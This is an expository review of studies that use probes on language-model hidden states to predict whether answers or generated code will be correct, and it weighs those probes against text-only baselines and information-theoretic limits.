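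Researchers can test each explanation. If the probe detects difficulty, a classifier that sees only the text of the question, or a probe on a different model, should predict success about as well. If it detects familiarity, another model's hidden states should be less useful, because familiarity depends on what a particular model saw in training. If the hidden state already contains the answer, the model should be able to give that answer early when prompted for it.

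Like any predictor that sees only the prompt, such a probe cannot rank several programs for one task.

### A probe on 444 coding tasks

In June 2026, Di Cicco tested whether the hidden state of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at the end of a coding prompt predicts if the program it writes will pass the tests. The model wrote one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 178 (40.1%) passed. Di Cicco trained a logistic regression probe on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the other 20%. Across 50 random splits, the mean AUROC was 0.881.

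He used only the last eight of the model's 36 layers. They performed almost equally well, and the training procedure most often selected layers 29 and 30, the earliest of the eight. Even earlier layers might therefore do as well or better.

The obvious worry is that the probe detects some simple property of the prompt, such as its length. A logistic regression that used only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.657, so length does carry some information about success. Di Cicco removed its effect from the hidden states by residualisation, which works as follows:

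1. Take one of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state. Using the training tasks, fit a straight line that predicts this number from the prompt length $n$.
2. Subtract the line's prediction from the actual value, for both the training tasks and the test tasks. What remains is the residual:

$$\tilde h_d = h_d - (\hat\alpha_d + \hat\beta_d\, n)$$

3. Do the same for the other 2,559 numbers, each with its own intercept $\hat\alpha_d$ and slope $\hat\beta_d$.
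4. Train and test the probe on the residuals instead of the original numbers.
5. Fit new lines for every split, so that the test tasks never influence them.

Suppose one of the numbers tends to start at 0.1 and rise by 0.002 with each token in the prompt. The line gives 0.7 for a prompt of 300 tokens and 1.5 for a prompt of 700. If the actual values are 0.9 and 1.4, the residuals are 0.2 and −0.1. The longer prompt has the higher value but the lower residual, because its value is low for a prompt of that length.

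After this step, no weighted sum of the 2,560 numbers correlated linearly with prompt length in the training data. The probe's AUROC was still 0.842.

A straight-line fit can't remove every trace of length. A number that is high for both very short and very long prompts, for example, would keep most of that pattern. But leftover length information can't explain an AUROC of 0.842, because the three nonlinear models Di Cicco trained on prompt length alone scored no higher than 0.657.

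Residualisation can also remove too much. If harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, subtracting the effect of length also removes some information about difficulty. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 therefore doesn't mean the original probe was measuring length itself.

The bigger limitation is that length is only one feature of a text. A task description also contains mathematical terms, examples and limits on input size, which can all indicate how hard the task is. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, but Di Cicco did not compare the probe with these categories or with the words of the prompt. The test also compares different questions, so the probe can do well just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. A stricter test, such as Kirin's controlled comparison, measures how much the hidden states improve a predictor that already has other evidence.

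The labels may also favour the probe, because the limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt may have cut off programs for tasks that need long answers. The reported 95% interval of ±0.008 covers only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks, so results on new tasks could differ by more.

### Why the result fell from 0.931

An earlier version of the study reported an AUROC of 0.931. The revised text does not discuss the change, but the pass rates suggest that the labels were different:

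| | Earlier data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that passed | 14.0% | 40.1% |
| Failed tasks solved at the second attempt | 29.1% | 5.3% |
| AUROC of prompt length alone | 0.720 | 0.657 |

When its code failed, the model was shown that code and the error message and could try again. In the earlier data, about 62 tasks passed on the first attempt and 111 more on the second, for a total of 173. In the revised data, 178 passed on the first attempt and only 14 more on the second.

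The totals are so close that many of the original failures probably had a cause that the error message made easy to fix, such as how a program had to read its input. In the earlier data, the tasks solved on the second attempt had also produced more runtime errors and fewer wrong outputs than the other tasks. If such failures depended on the task's format, a probe could have predicted them from the format, which would have raised its AUROC. This is an inference from the published numbers, but a change in labels would also explain why prompt length became a worse predictor.

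The choice of layer can't account for the difference. The earlier version used layer 30 throughout, while the revised version uses a layer selected on the training data, but the eight layers' cross-validation scores differ by only 0.005 in the revised data.

Di Cicco had also reported that the shift in the hidden state between a failed attempt and the next one predicted whether the repair would work. The revised version drops this claim because the change left only 14 successful second attempts.

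### Word counts as a baseline

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used a better text baseline, a linear classifier that predicts success from the prompt's TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores. TF-IDF counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts. The baseline ignores word order and uses no information about programming beyond what the classifier can learn from the labels.

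For code, the task was to predict whether at least one of five programs for a LiveCodeBench task passed. The best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a word-count classifier. Prompt length alone gave 0.59 to 0.64, so a probe that clearly beats a length baseline may be only slightly better than word counts.

The probes worked best for the weakest models. Their AUROC was 0.90 and 0.91 for two small Qwen2.5-Coder models that solved about 15% of the tasks, and 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 77% to 79%. When a model solves only the easiest tasks, a probe can do well by recognising those tasks, but a stronger model's failures are harder to predict from the task.

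The probes had a clearer advantage on mathematics, where they beat word counts by 0.05 to 0.20 in every setting. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

### Difficulty for people and for models

Lugoloobi and colleagues also asked whether the hidden states reflect how hard a problem is for people or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, each with a difficulty rating based on the results of secondary school students. One set of probes predicted this rating, and another set predicted how often the model solved the problem.

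Human difficulty was much easier to predict than the model's success rate. The rank correlation between prediction and label was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate. Word counts alone had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, so much of what makes a problem hard for students is visible in its wording.

But the probes for model success detected more than human difficulty. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes' scores predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did, so the hidden states contain some information about what is hard for this model in particular, or at least for language models in general.

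Human and model difficulty differed more when the model reasoned longer before answering. GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right, averaged over the three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Word counts | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
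| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The text baselines declined along with the probe, so a change in the hidden states is probably not the only cause. With more reasoning, the model solves many of the problems that look hard, and it becomes harder to predict from the question which ones it will still get wrong.

The figures in the table are less precise than they look. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and the model got 28 of them right with high effort, so a third of the average AUROC in the last row depends on two wrong answers. The 2,975 test questions from school competitions give firmer evidence. On these, the probe's correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 and then 0.40 as effort increased, while the correlation for word counts fell from 0.42 to 0.31 and then 0.25.

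It is unclear whether the information disappears or becomes harder for a linear probe to extract. At high effort, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC in the table from 0.64 to 0.76. But on the school competition problems, the network's correlation was 0.11, far below the linear probe's 0.40. On code, more reasoning had no clear effect on the linear probe, whose AUROC was 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 at the three effort levels.

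GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Long reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of failure for this model.

### Familiar facts

Whether a model answers a factual question correctly depends more on how familiar the subject is than on how difficult the question is. Giving someone's birth date requires no reasoning, but a model is more likely to have learned it if the person is famous.

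In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the hidden states that predicts success on such questions. They took the difference between the average hidden state for questions a model got right and the average for questions it got wrong. They found the direction using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and then tested it on other kinds of questions. They compared it with a classifier trained on text embeddings of the questions, which are vectors from a separate OpenAI model that represent the meaning of a text. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

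| Test questions | Direction in the hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

When the training and test questions both came from TriviaQA, the text classifier did better than the hidden states for five of the six models. On most of the other question types, the hidden states did much better, so testing only on TriviaQA would have wrongly suggested that they add nothing. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics a model is good at, which didn't help with questions about cities or birth years.

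The most extreme scores fit the idea that the direction measures familiarity. Among the questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those with the highest scores were about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt told them to give an answer. These questions had even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong.

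On GSM8K, the direction's predictions were close to guessing. The same direction worked well on sums like 5 plus 2, so numbers alone were not the problem. GSM8K takes several steps of reasoning, and knowing the relevant facts doesn't ensure that the steps will be right. Directions trained on GSM8K predicted success on it, so the hidden states contain relevant information, but along a different direction. The original direction may also fail on code, where success also depends on more than recalling facts.

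In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a classifier made of many decision trees to predict correctness from the hidden state at the first token of the answer. They tested it on TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Its accuracy was about 75%, but always giving the more common label would be right 63% of the time on average. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the classifier's accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 73.5% for always giving the more common label, and its AUROC was only 0.62. Across all six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU.

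On TriviaQA, a different way of using the hidden states worked better for every model. Liu and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They then summarised these probabilities by their entropy and by the rank of the token the model chose. A classifier based on these summaries had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. The study compared the probes with the models' stated confidence but not with a classifier given the text of the question.

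### Predicting disagreement from one pass

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict whether a model's answers would disagree instead of whether one answer is correct. Sampling ten answers to every question is expensive, so the aim is to do it only during training:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and calculate their semantic entropy.
2. Label each question as high or low in entropy, using a threshold.
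3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from a single hidden state, which can come from the last token of the prompt or from near the end of one answer.
4. For a new question, run the model once and use the probe's score in place of the entropy.

The training labels require no answer key. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes transferred to new datasets better than probes trained directly on correctness. This may be because the spread of the answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world and on the benchmark's answer key.

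The probes also have the main weakness of semantic entropy, which misses mistakes that a model makes in every sample. The experiments used questions with short or sentence-length answers. Creating the labels for code would require clustering programs by behaviour instead of by natural-language inference.

### As the reasoning proceeds

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states predict correctness better as a model works through a problem. They used multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA), olympiad problems and Chinese school mathematics exercises. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, taken at the end of the prompt and after each further 10% of the answer.

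For comparison, BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained to predict correctness from the text. Half of the answers in each dataset were correct, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model and problems | BERT, before the answer | Probe, before the answer | BERT, full answer | Probe, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 75.9% |
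| Llama, school | 66.2% | 69.1% | 62.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, school | 65.5% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 71.4% |

Before the answer was written, the probe predicted success better than BERT did, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test questions per dataset, the smaller differences could be due to chance. BERT also handles mathematical text poorly, and its predictions for Llama's answers were worse when it had the full text, which suggests that it could not follow the reasoning. A stronger text model might close the gap.

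The full answer hardly improved the prediction for Llama on olympiad and school problems, but on algebra it improved both models' probes by 9 to 16 points. Part of Mistral's gain arose because the model often wrote in its wrong answers that the question or the answer options must contain a mistake, a clue that even BERT could use.

If Llama's hidden states predict success as well at the start of its reasoning as at the end, the model might already have worked out the answer at the start. Afzal and colleagues checked this by interrupting Llama and telling it to answer immediately. Halfway through the reasoning, this answer matched the eventual one in only 28% of olympiad problems, 42% of school problems and 40% of algebra problems. Some of the mismatch comes from the interruption itself, because even after 99% of the reasoning the olympiad answers matched only 57% of the time. Still, the result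 gives little support to the idea that the early hidden state contains a finished solution. A probe could instead predict success by recognising hard problems.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a linear probe on Qwen3-8B predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, which are too few to contain any of the solution. The data were 1,500 problems from MATH, half easy and half hard.

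Most of the probe's overall AUROC of 0.84 comes from the mixture of easy and hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half, so a predictor given only the half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. Within each half, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, rising to 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens. The probe therefore detects more than which half a problem came from, but this may still be difficulty, which also varies within each half.

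The overall AUROC declined later in the reasoning. David attributes this to the model finishing easy problems quickly. A test after 256 tokens therefore includes mostly hard problems, and telling easy ones from hard ones can no longer raise the probe's AUROC. A decline like this doesn't mean that the hidden states lose information.

David's labels have the same problem as Di Cicco's, but worse. The model had to finish within 512 tokens, which is very few for a reasoning model, and 566 of the 1,500 runs reached that limit. Many answers must have counted as wrong because they were incomplete.

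### Diffusion models that write code

Most language models write from left to right, so they compute the hidden state at the last prompt token before writing any code. A diffusion language model instead starts with blank positions for the whole answer and fills them in over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. Researchers can therefore read hidden states for every part of a program while most of it is still blank.

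*Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026) used linear probes on hidden states to predict whether programs written by two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, would pass their tests. Each model wrote programs for 257 MBPP tasks in 128 steps, and 41% to 44% of the programs passed. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.76 at the start, when all positions were blank. The AUROC peaked at 0.84 for LLaDA, halfway through the process, and at 0.87 for Dream, at the last step.

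The most informative control used a different model. Chiu and Liu gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the diffusion models would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.76, the same as for the diffusion models' own hidden states at the start. Qwen's hidden states can't contain LLaDA's plan for a program. They can reflect how hard the task is, and that was enough to match the probe on LLaDA itself. (Dream is a weaker test because its developers built it from Qwen2.5.)

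A second experiment supports the same conclusion, though it used structured JSON data instead of programs. Because diffusion models can produce different answers from different random starting points, Chiu and Liu started five answers for each task, scored them with the probe after the first step, and completed only the one with the highest score. This did not raise the success rate. The probe's early scores predicted which tasks would go badly but did not help pick the best attempt at a given task.

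Chiu and Liu read Qwen's hidden states only at the end of the prompt, so their comparison doesn't establish their claim that the later rise in AUROC is unique to diffusion models. Klassert's probes on left-to-right models also improved on LiveCodeBench once the code was finished. Both kinds of model compute the later hidden states from text that contains most or all of the program, including any mistakes.

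Program length does not explain the late result. When Chiu and Liu matched correct and incorrect programs by length, the probe's AUROC on MBPP stayed at 0.84 and 0.87. A classifier they trained on a few features of the output, such as its length and whether it contained a function definition, had an AUROC of 0.68 for LLaDA and 0.67 for Dream. These features carry almost no information about what the code does, so a classifier given the programs themselves could come much closer to the probe's AUROC.

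## What the text alone gives away

In principle, a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer can match any probe on the hidden states, because a model with fixed weights computes those states from the text alone. Sampling involves chance, but the tokens record the outcome of every random choice.

Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. Let $X$ be the text, $H$ the hidden states and $Y$ the correctness label. Because $X$ determines $H$, the two together contain no more information about $Y$ than $X$ alone:

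$$I(X;Y) = I(X,H;Y) = I(H;Y) + I(X;Y \mid H) \geq I(H;Y)$$

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. The result, $I(H;Y) \leq I(X;Y)$, is a case of the data-processing inequality, so no computation on the text can add information about the label.

The text determines the hidden states only if it includes everything the model processed and the weights stay the same. If a provider hides the model's reasoning and shows only the final answer, the hidden states can contain information that the visible text lacks. In a dataset of answers by several models, the hidden states can reveal which model wrote an answer even if the text doesn't.

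The inequality compares ideal predictors, which assign the right probability to every possible text. A classifier trained on a few hundred labelled answers is far from ideal, and it may extract the same information much more easily from hidden states than from the text.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that takes the predictor's limits into account. In their example, an encrypted message and its plain version have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a program that processes ordinary language can use only the plain version, so decrypting the message adds usable information.

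The definition starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor $f$ reads an input $x$ and gives each possible label $y$ a probability $f[x](y)$. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

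Usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with predicting from no input at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Code illustrates the difference well, because the task description and the program together determine whether the program is correct. Suppose a model equally often writes two programs for task 121 that differ in only two lines. The correct program has `for i in range(0, len(lst), 2)` and `if lst[i] % 2 == 1`. The other has `for i in range(1, len(lst), 2)` and `if lst[i] % 2 == 0`, so it adds up the even numbers at odd positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, it returns 8 instead of 12.

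These lines contain one 0, one 1 and two 2s in both programs, so the word counts are identical. A predictor that uses only word counts must give both programs the same probability. The best value is 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). The penalty would be the same with no input, so the text contains no usable information for this predictor. A predictor that can run the program has a penalty of 0, so for it the same text contains 1 bit of usable information.

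Suppose a linear probe on the hidden states gives the true label a probability of 0.9 every time. Its penalty is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, so the hidden states contain at least 0.85 bits of usable information for linear classifiers. The model's layers would already have connected each number to its role in the program. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the features only make existing information easier to use.

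Counting pairs of neighbouring words would separate these two programs, since `(0` and `(1` are different pairs. It would fail if each program set the starting position in one place and used it in another.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what one signal adds to another. For hidden states and text it is

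$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, H)$$

This is always zero for unlimited predictors and can be positive for limited ones. So when a probe does better than a text classifier, the text may still contain everything the probe uses. The classifier may be too simple to extract it or may have had too few examples. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from data with an error bound that shrinks as the number of examples grows and is larger for more flexible sets of predictors. A large language model fine-tuned on 300 questions could therefore do worse than a linear probe just because it had too little data.

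### What a text reader has to learn about the model

A text reader is a separate model trained to predict correctness from the text alone. Whether a finished program is correct depends only on the program and its specification, so a perfect reader wouldn't need any information about the author. Information about the author's usual mistakes may still help an imperfect reader.

One model may solve a task that another fails, even when both receive the same prompt. To predict a particular model's success, a classifier that reads only the prompt therefore needs to learn from a record of which tasks that model has solved. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who compared text-embedding classifiers with hidden states, trained a separate text-embedding classifier for each language model on that model's right and wrong answers.

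*From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) uses the same idea to describe 260 models by their results on about 31,000 questions. It weights each question's text embedding by the model's result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) minus the share of all models that answered correctly. If 90% of models solve a question, a success gets a weight of 0.1 and a failure gets −0.9, so an unusual failure affects the model's description much more than an ordinary success.

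### From length to fine-tuned readers

The simplest text predictor is length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on a Llama model's answers to three sets of factual questions. The length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.784 for perplexity (a form of token confidence) and 0.773 for semantic entropy. On code, prompt length alone did about as well as answer length did on these factual questions.

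Length can predict errors better when answers contain many separate claims. In *HalluCXR* (2026), several models interpreted chest X-rays, and output length predicted with an AUROC of 0.782 whether the output contained a false finding. A longer report has more places for an error. But the error rate did not rise steadily with length. Among the shortest fifth of outputs, 59% contained an error, compared with 35% of the next fifth and 97% of the longest. One model that wrote short, poor reports caused the high rate among the shortest outputs, so length was predictive partly because it varied with which model had written the text.

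A classifier that uses word counts, usually weighted by TF-IDF, can detect a question's topic and telltale words in it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. Nearly all of these recent questions mention a year, so text features identified them with about 95% accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B answered 47% of the older questions correctly but only 20% of the recent ones. A classifier that sees only the text can therefore predict many of the model's errors from the date in the question.

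Kazei compared a probe with four simple baselines, including TF-IDF and a classifier that also had the question's topic and intended difficulty. At predicting correctness, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline on the full set of questions and 2.5 points less accurate on a subset of obscure ones. Neither difference was larger than the variation between test folds.

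But the result depended a lot on the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, the probe's advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. It was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei's proposed explanation is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. None of the baselines used text embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, so a stronger text-based predictor might close part of the gap for Llama.

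The amount of text available also affects how much hidden states add. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures their contribution beyond a baseline of text features, token probabilities and agreement between samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B usually explained its choice. Hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.060 when the baseline's only text was the chosen option, and by 0.039 when the baseline also included the full response. Qwen2.5-7B usually gave just a letter, so including its full response added little information, and the gain from hidden states stayed at about 0.03.

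In another task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a known attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if the number did not exist. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers in the answer had an AUROC of 0.983. The same invented numbers could occur in both the training and test data, so the classifier could memorise which ones were false. The full baseline reached 0.989, and adding hidden states raised that by less than 0.002.

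Unlike word counts, text embeddings represent the meaning of the whole passage. A fine-tuned reader is a language model whose weights are trained on the correctness labels, so it can also learn which details matter. More capable readers can in principle extract more from the text, but simpler ones often do better on small datasets, as Kirin's experiments show.

### Question-side shortcuts

A text reader that sees only the question can often succeed by recognising what kind of question it is. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such shortcuts in common benchmarks:

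- **Topic.** If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the subject of a question predicts success, whether or not the model has the particular fact.
- **Form.** Llama 3 8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in Mintaka correctly, but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Even a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.
- **Faulty answer keys.** ParaRel asks in which field Daniel Bernoulli worked and accepts only physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Right answers to such questions often count as wrong, so a predictor can gain by giving a low score to every question about someone's field of work.

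Hidden states at the start of an answer also contain the topic and form of the question, so a probe can use the same shortcuts. Seo and colleagues estimate their effect in four steps:

1. Let Llama 3 8B answer the questions, and label each answer as correct or incorrect.
2. Give only the questions to sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector.
3. Train a classifier to predict Llama's results from these vectors. Its performance is the approximate question-side effect.
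4. Train a similar classifier on Llama's hidden states at the first position of the answer, and subtract the question-side effect from its performance.

sBERT was chosen because it can represent what a question is about but is too small to hold most of the facts that Llama has learned.

The table gives the AUROC of both classifiers. In some versions of the datasets, Seo and colleagues left out question types that are easy to guess. In others, they trained the classifiers on some topics and tested them on different ones. They report two values for the original HotpotQA, so the table gives both.

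| Questions | Question only (sBERT) | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, same and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 or 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.122 or 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
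| Explain (longer answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, a small model that saw only the question predicted correctness nearly as well as the probe. The probe's score fell from 0.888 to 0.703 on new topics, so the probe had also relied on the topic. The results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Token confidence held up better on new topics. Seo and colleagues asked the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the first token. On ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original questions and 0.731 on new topics, where it beat the probe. Their explanation is that a single number can encode little about a question's subject, so a classifier can't use it to recognise topics.

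Seo and colleagues interpret the difference between the two classifiers as the model's awareness of its own knowledge, but this subtraction is valid only if information about the question and information about the model are separate, and they overlap. The text of a question can show that it is about a famous person, and the model is also more likely to have learned the answer to such a question. The difference also depends on using sBERT to read the text, and a better text reader would make it smaller. The experiment does show that an AUROC of 0.8 on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the question. All the questions were about facts, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to reasoning or code.

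### A control that found almost nothing

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small neural network to predict from a model's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the question, whether its answer would be wrong. For Llama 2 7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the network was right 72.9% of the time. About half the answers in the data were correct, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

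To check whether the network was only recognising difficult questions, Alnuhait and colleagues retrained it on the model's word embeddings. These are the tokens' vectors before the first layer, so they contain the words of the question but none of the model's computation on them. Accuracy fell to 52.3%, and the researchers concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to the original result.

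The control shows only that an average of word embeddings was not enough to represent the question. Such an average is close to a word count, since it ignores word order and how the words relate. The two programs for task 121 would have identical averages too. sBERT also starts from word embeddings, but its layers combine them into a representation of the whole sentence. The drop from 72.9% to 52.3% may come as much from losing the meaning of the whole question as from losing information about the model's knowledge.

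The choice of data also matters. MedMCQA has one broad subject and one type of question, so the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe would help less there. On ParaRel, where success rates vary widely by topic, their question-only classifier was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for always giving the more common label. On new topics, it was right only 55.1% of the time, which is worse than always giving the more common label on those topics. The two studies largely agree once the topic shortcut is removed.

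The 52.3% is also based on little data. MedMCQA contributed 1,400 training questions and 300 test questions, so the 95% margin of error is nearly six points. The same control had an accuracy of 54.9% to 55.6% when the last few tokens of the question were missing, which suggests the true value may be a little above guessing. Including the embeddings of the model's answer raised accuracy to 63.9%, so even averaged word embeddings contain some information about whether a finished answer is correct.

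Alnuhait and colleagues ran the control only on MedMCQA, but their most striking result was on MMLU, where the network predicted Llama 2 7B's errors from the question with 91.9% accuracy, and with 91.7% when the last three tokens were missing. They had turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. A model is more likely to match a single number than a long phrase, so the form of the question could have largely predicted whether the answer was marked correct. A text reader for MMLU would have tested this possibility.

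### Kirin's test before the answer

Kirin (November 2026 version) compared a probe with several text readers on the same stretch of text. The main model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and, unusually, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The probe took 24,576 numbers as input, drawn from three layers on each pass and averaged over the tokens.

Most of the tests used synthetic logic questions. In one question, the engine does not start and it is not raining. The question also gives two rules: if the engine starts, it is raining, and if the valve is not closed, it is raining. The model has to decide whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown. It is true, because if the valve were not closed, it would be raining.

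In earlier versions of the study, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. On 680 questions it had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for length and token confidence. But when Kirin examined the answers to 510 of these questions, 56% of the readable ones had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe may have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one, so he designed a new test:

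1. Sample four answers to each question, with a limit of 448 tokens.
2. Keep only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin chose this cut without looking at the labels, as the longest at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion.
3. Leave out answers that state a conclusion within those tokens, and answers that never give a readable one.
4. Train the predictors on some questions and test them on others.

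The first set had 599 questions. On the 412 test answers, 45 of which were incorrect, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence was close to guessing at 0.515. Kirin then tested three text-only predictors on the same tokens. One used TF-IDF, and the other two were fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model designed to analyze text, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a text generator.

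| Predictor (across-question test) | First set | First set, new labels | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.523 | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | – | – | 0.681 |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.523 | 0.701 |
| Probe | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.683 |
| Probe, token confidence and question features | – | – | 0.734 |

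On the first set, DeBERTa matched the probe, but this result is fragile. The language model often kept writing after it had answered and sometimes changed its answer. The original labels were based on the last answer in the text. When Kirin used the first one instead, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523. Neither the match nor the drop is strong evidence, because only 29 of the test answers were incorrect under the new labels and he trained each reader with a single random seed.

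### Question difficulty

A logic question gets harder as its proof gets longer. On the first set, the number of proof steps and the prompt length alone predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.686. Adding hidden states to a predictor that already used these two features and token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.073, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

For this check, Kirin now compresses only the hidden states with PCA before training the combined probe. Earlier, he compressed them together with the surface features. Because there were thousands of hidden-state numbers and only a handful of surface features, this almost erased the surface features, in one case leaving them 0.011% of the weight. The combined probe then scored the same as the hidden states alone, which made the surface features look useless.

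The second set tested difficulty directly, with 1,164 new questions that all needed three or four proof steps. Kirin fixed the analysis in advance and labelled each answer by its first conclusion. The baseline combined token confidence with six properties of the question: prompt length, the number of proof steps, variables, facts and rules, and which of the three options was correct.

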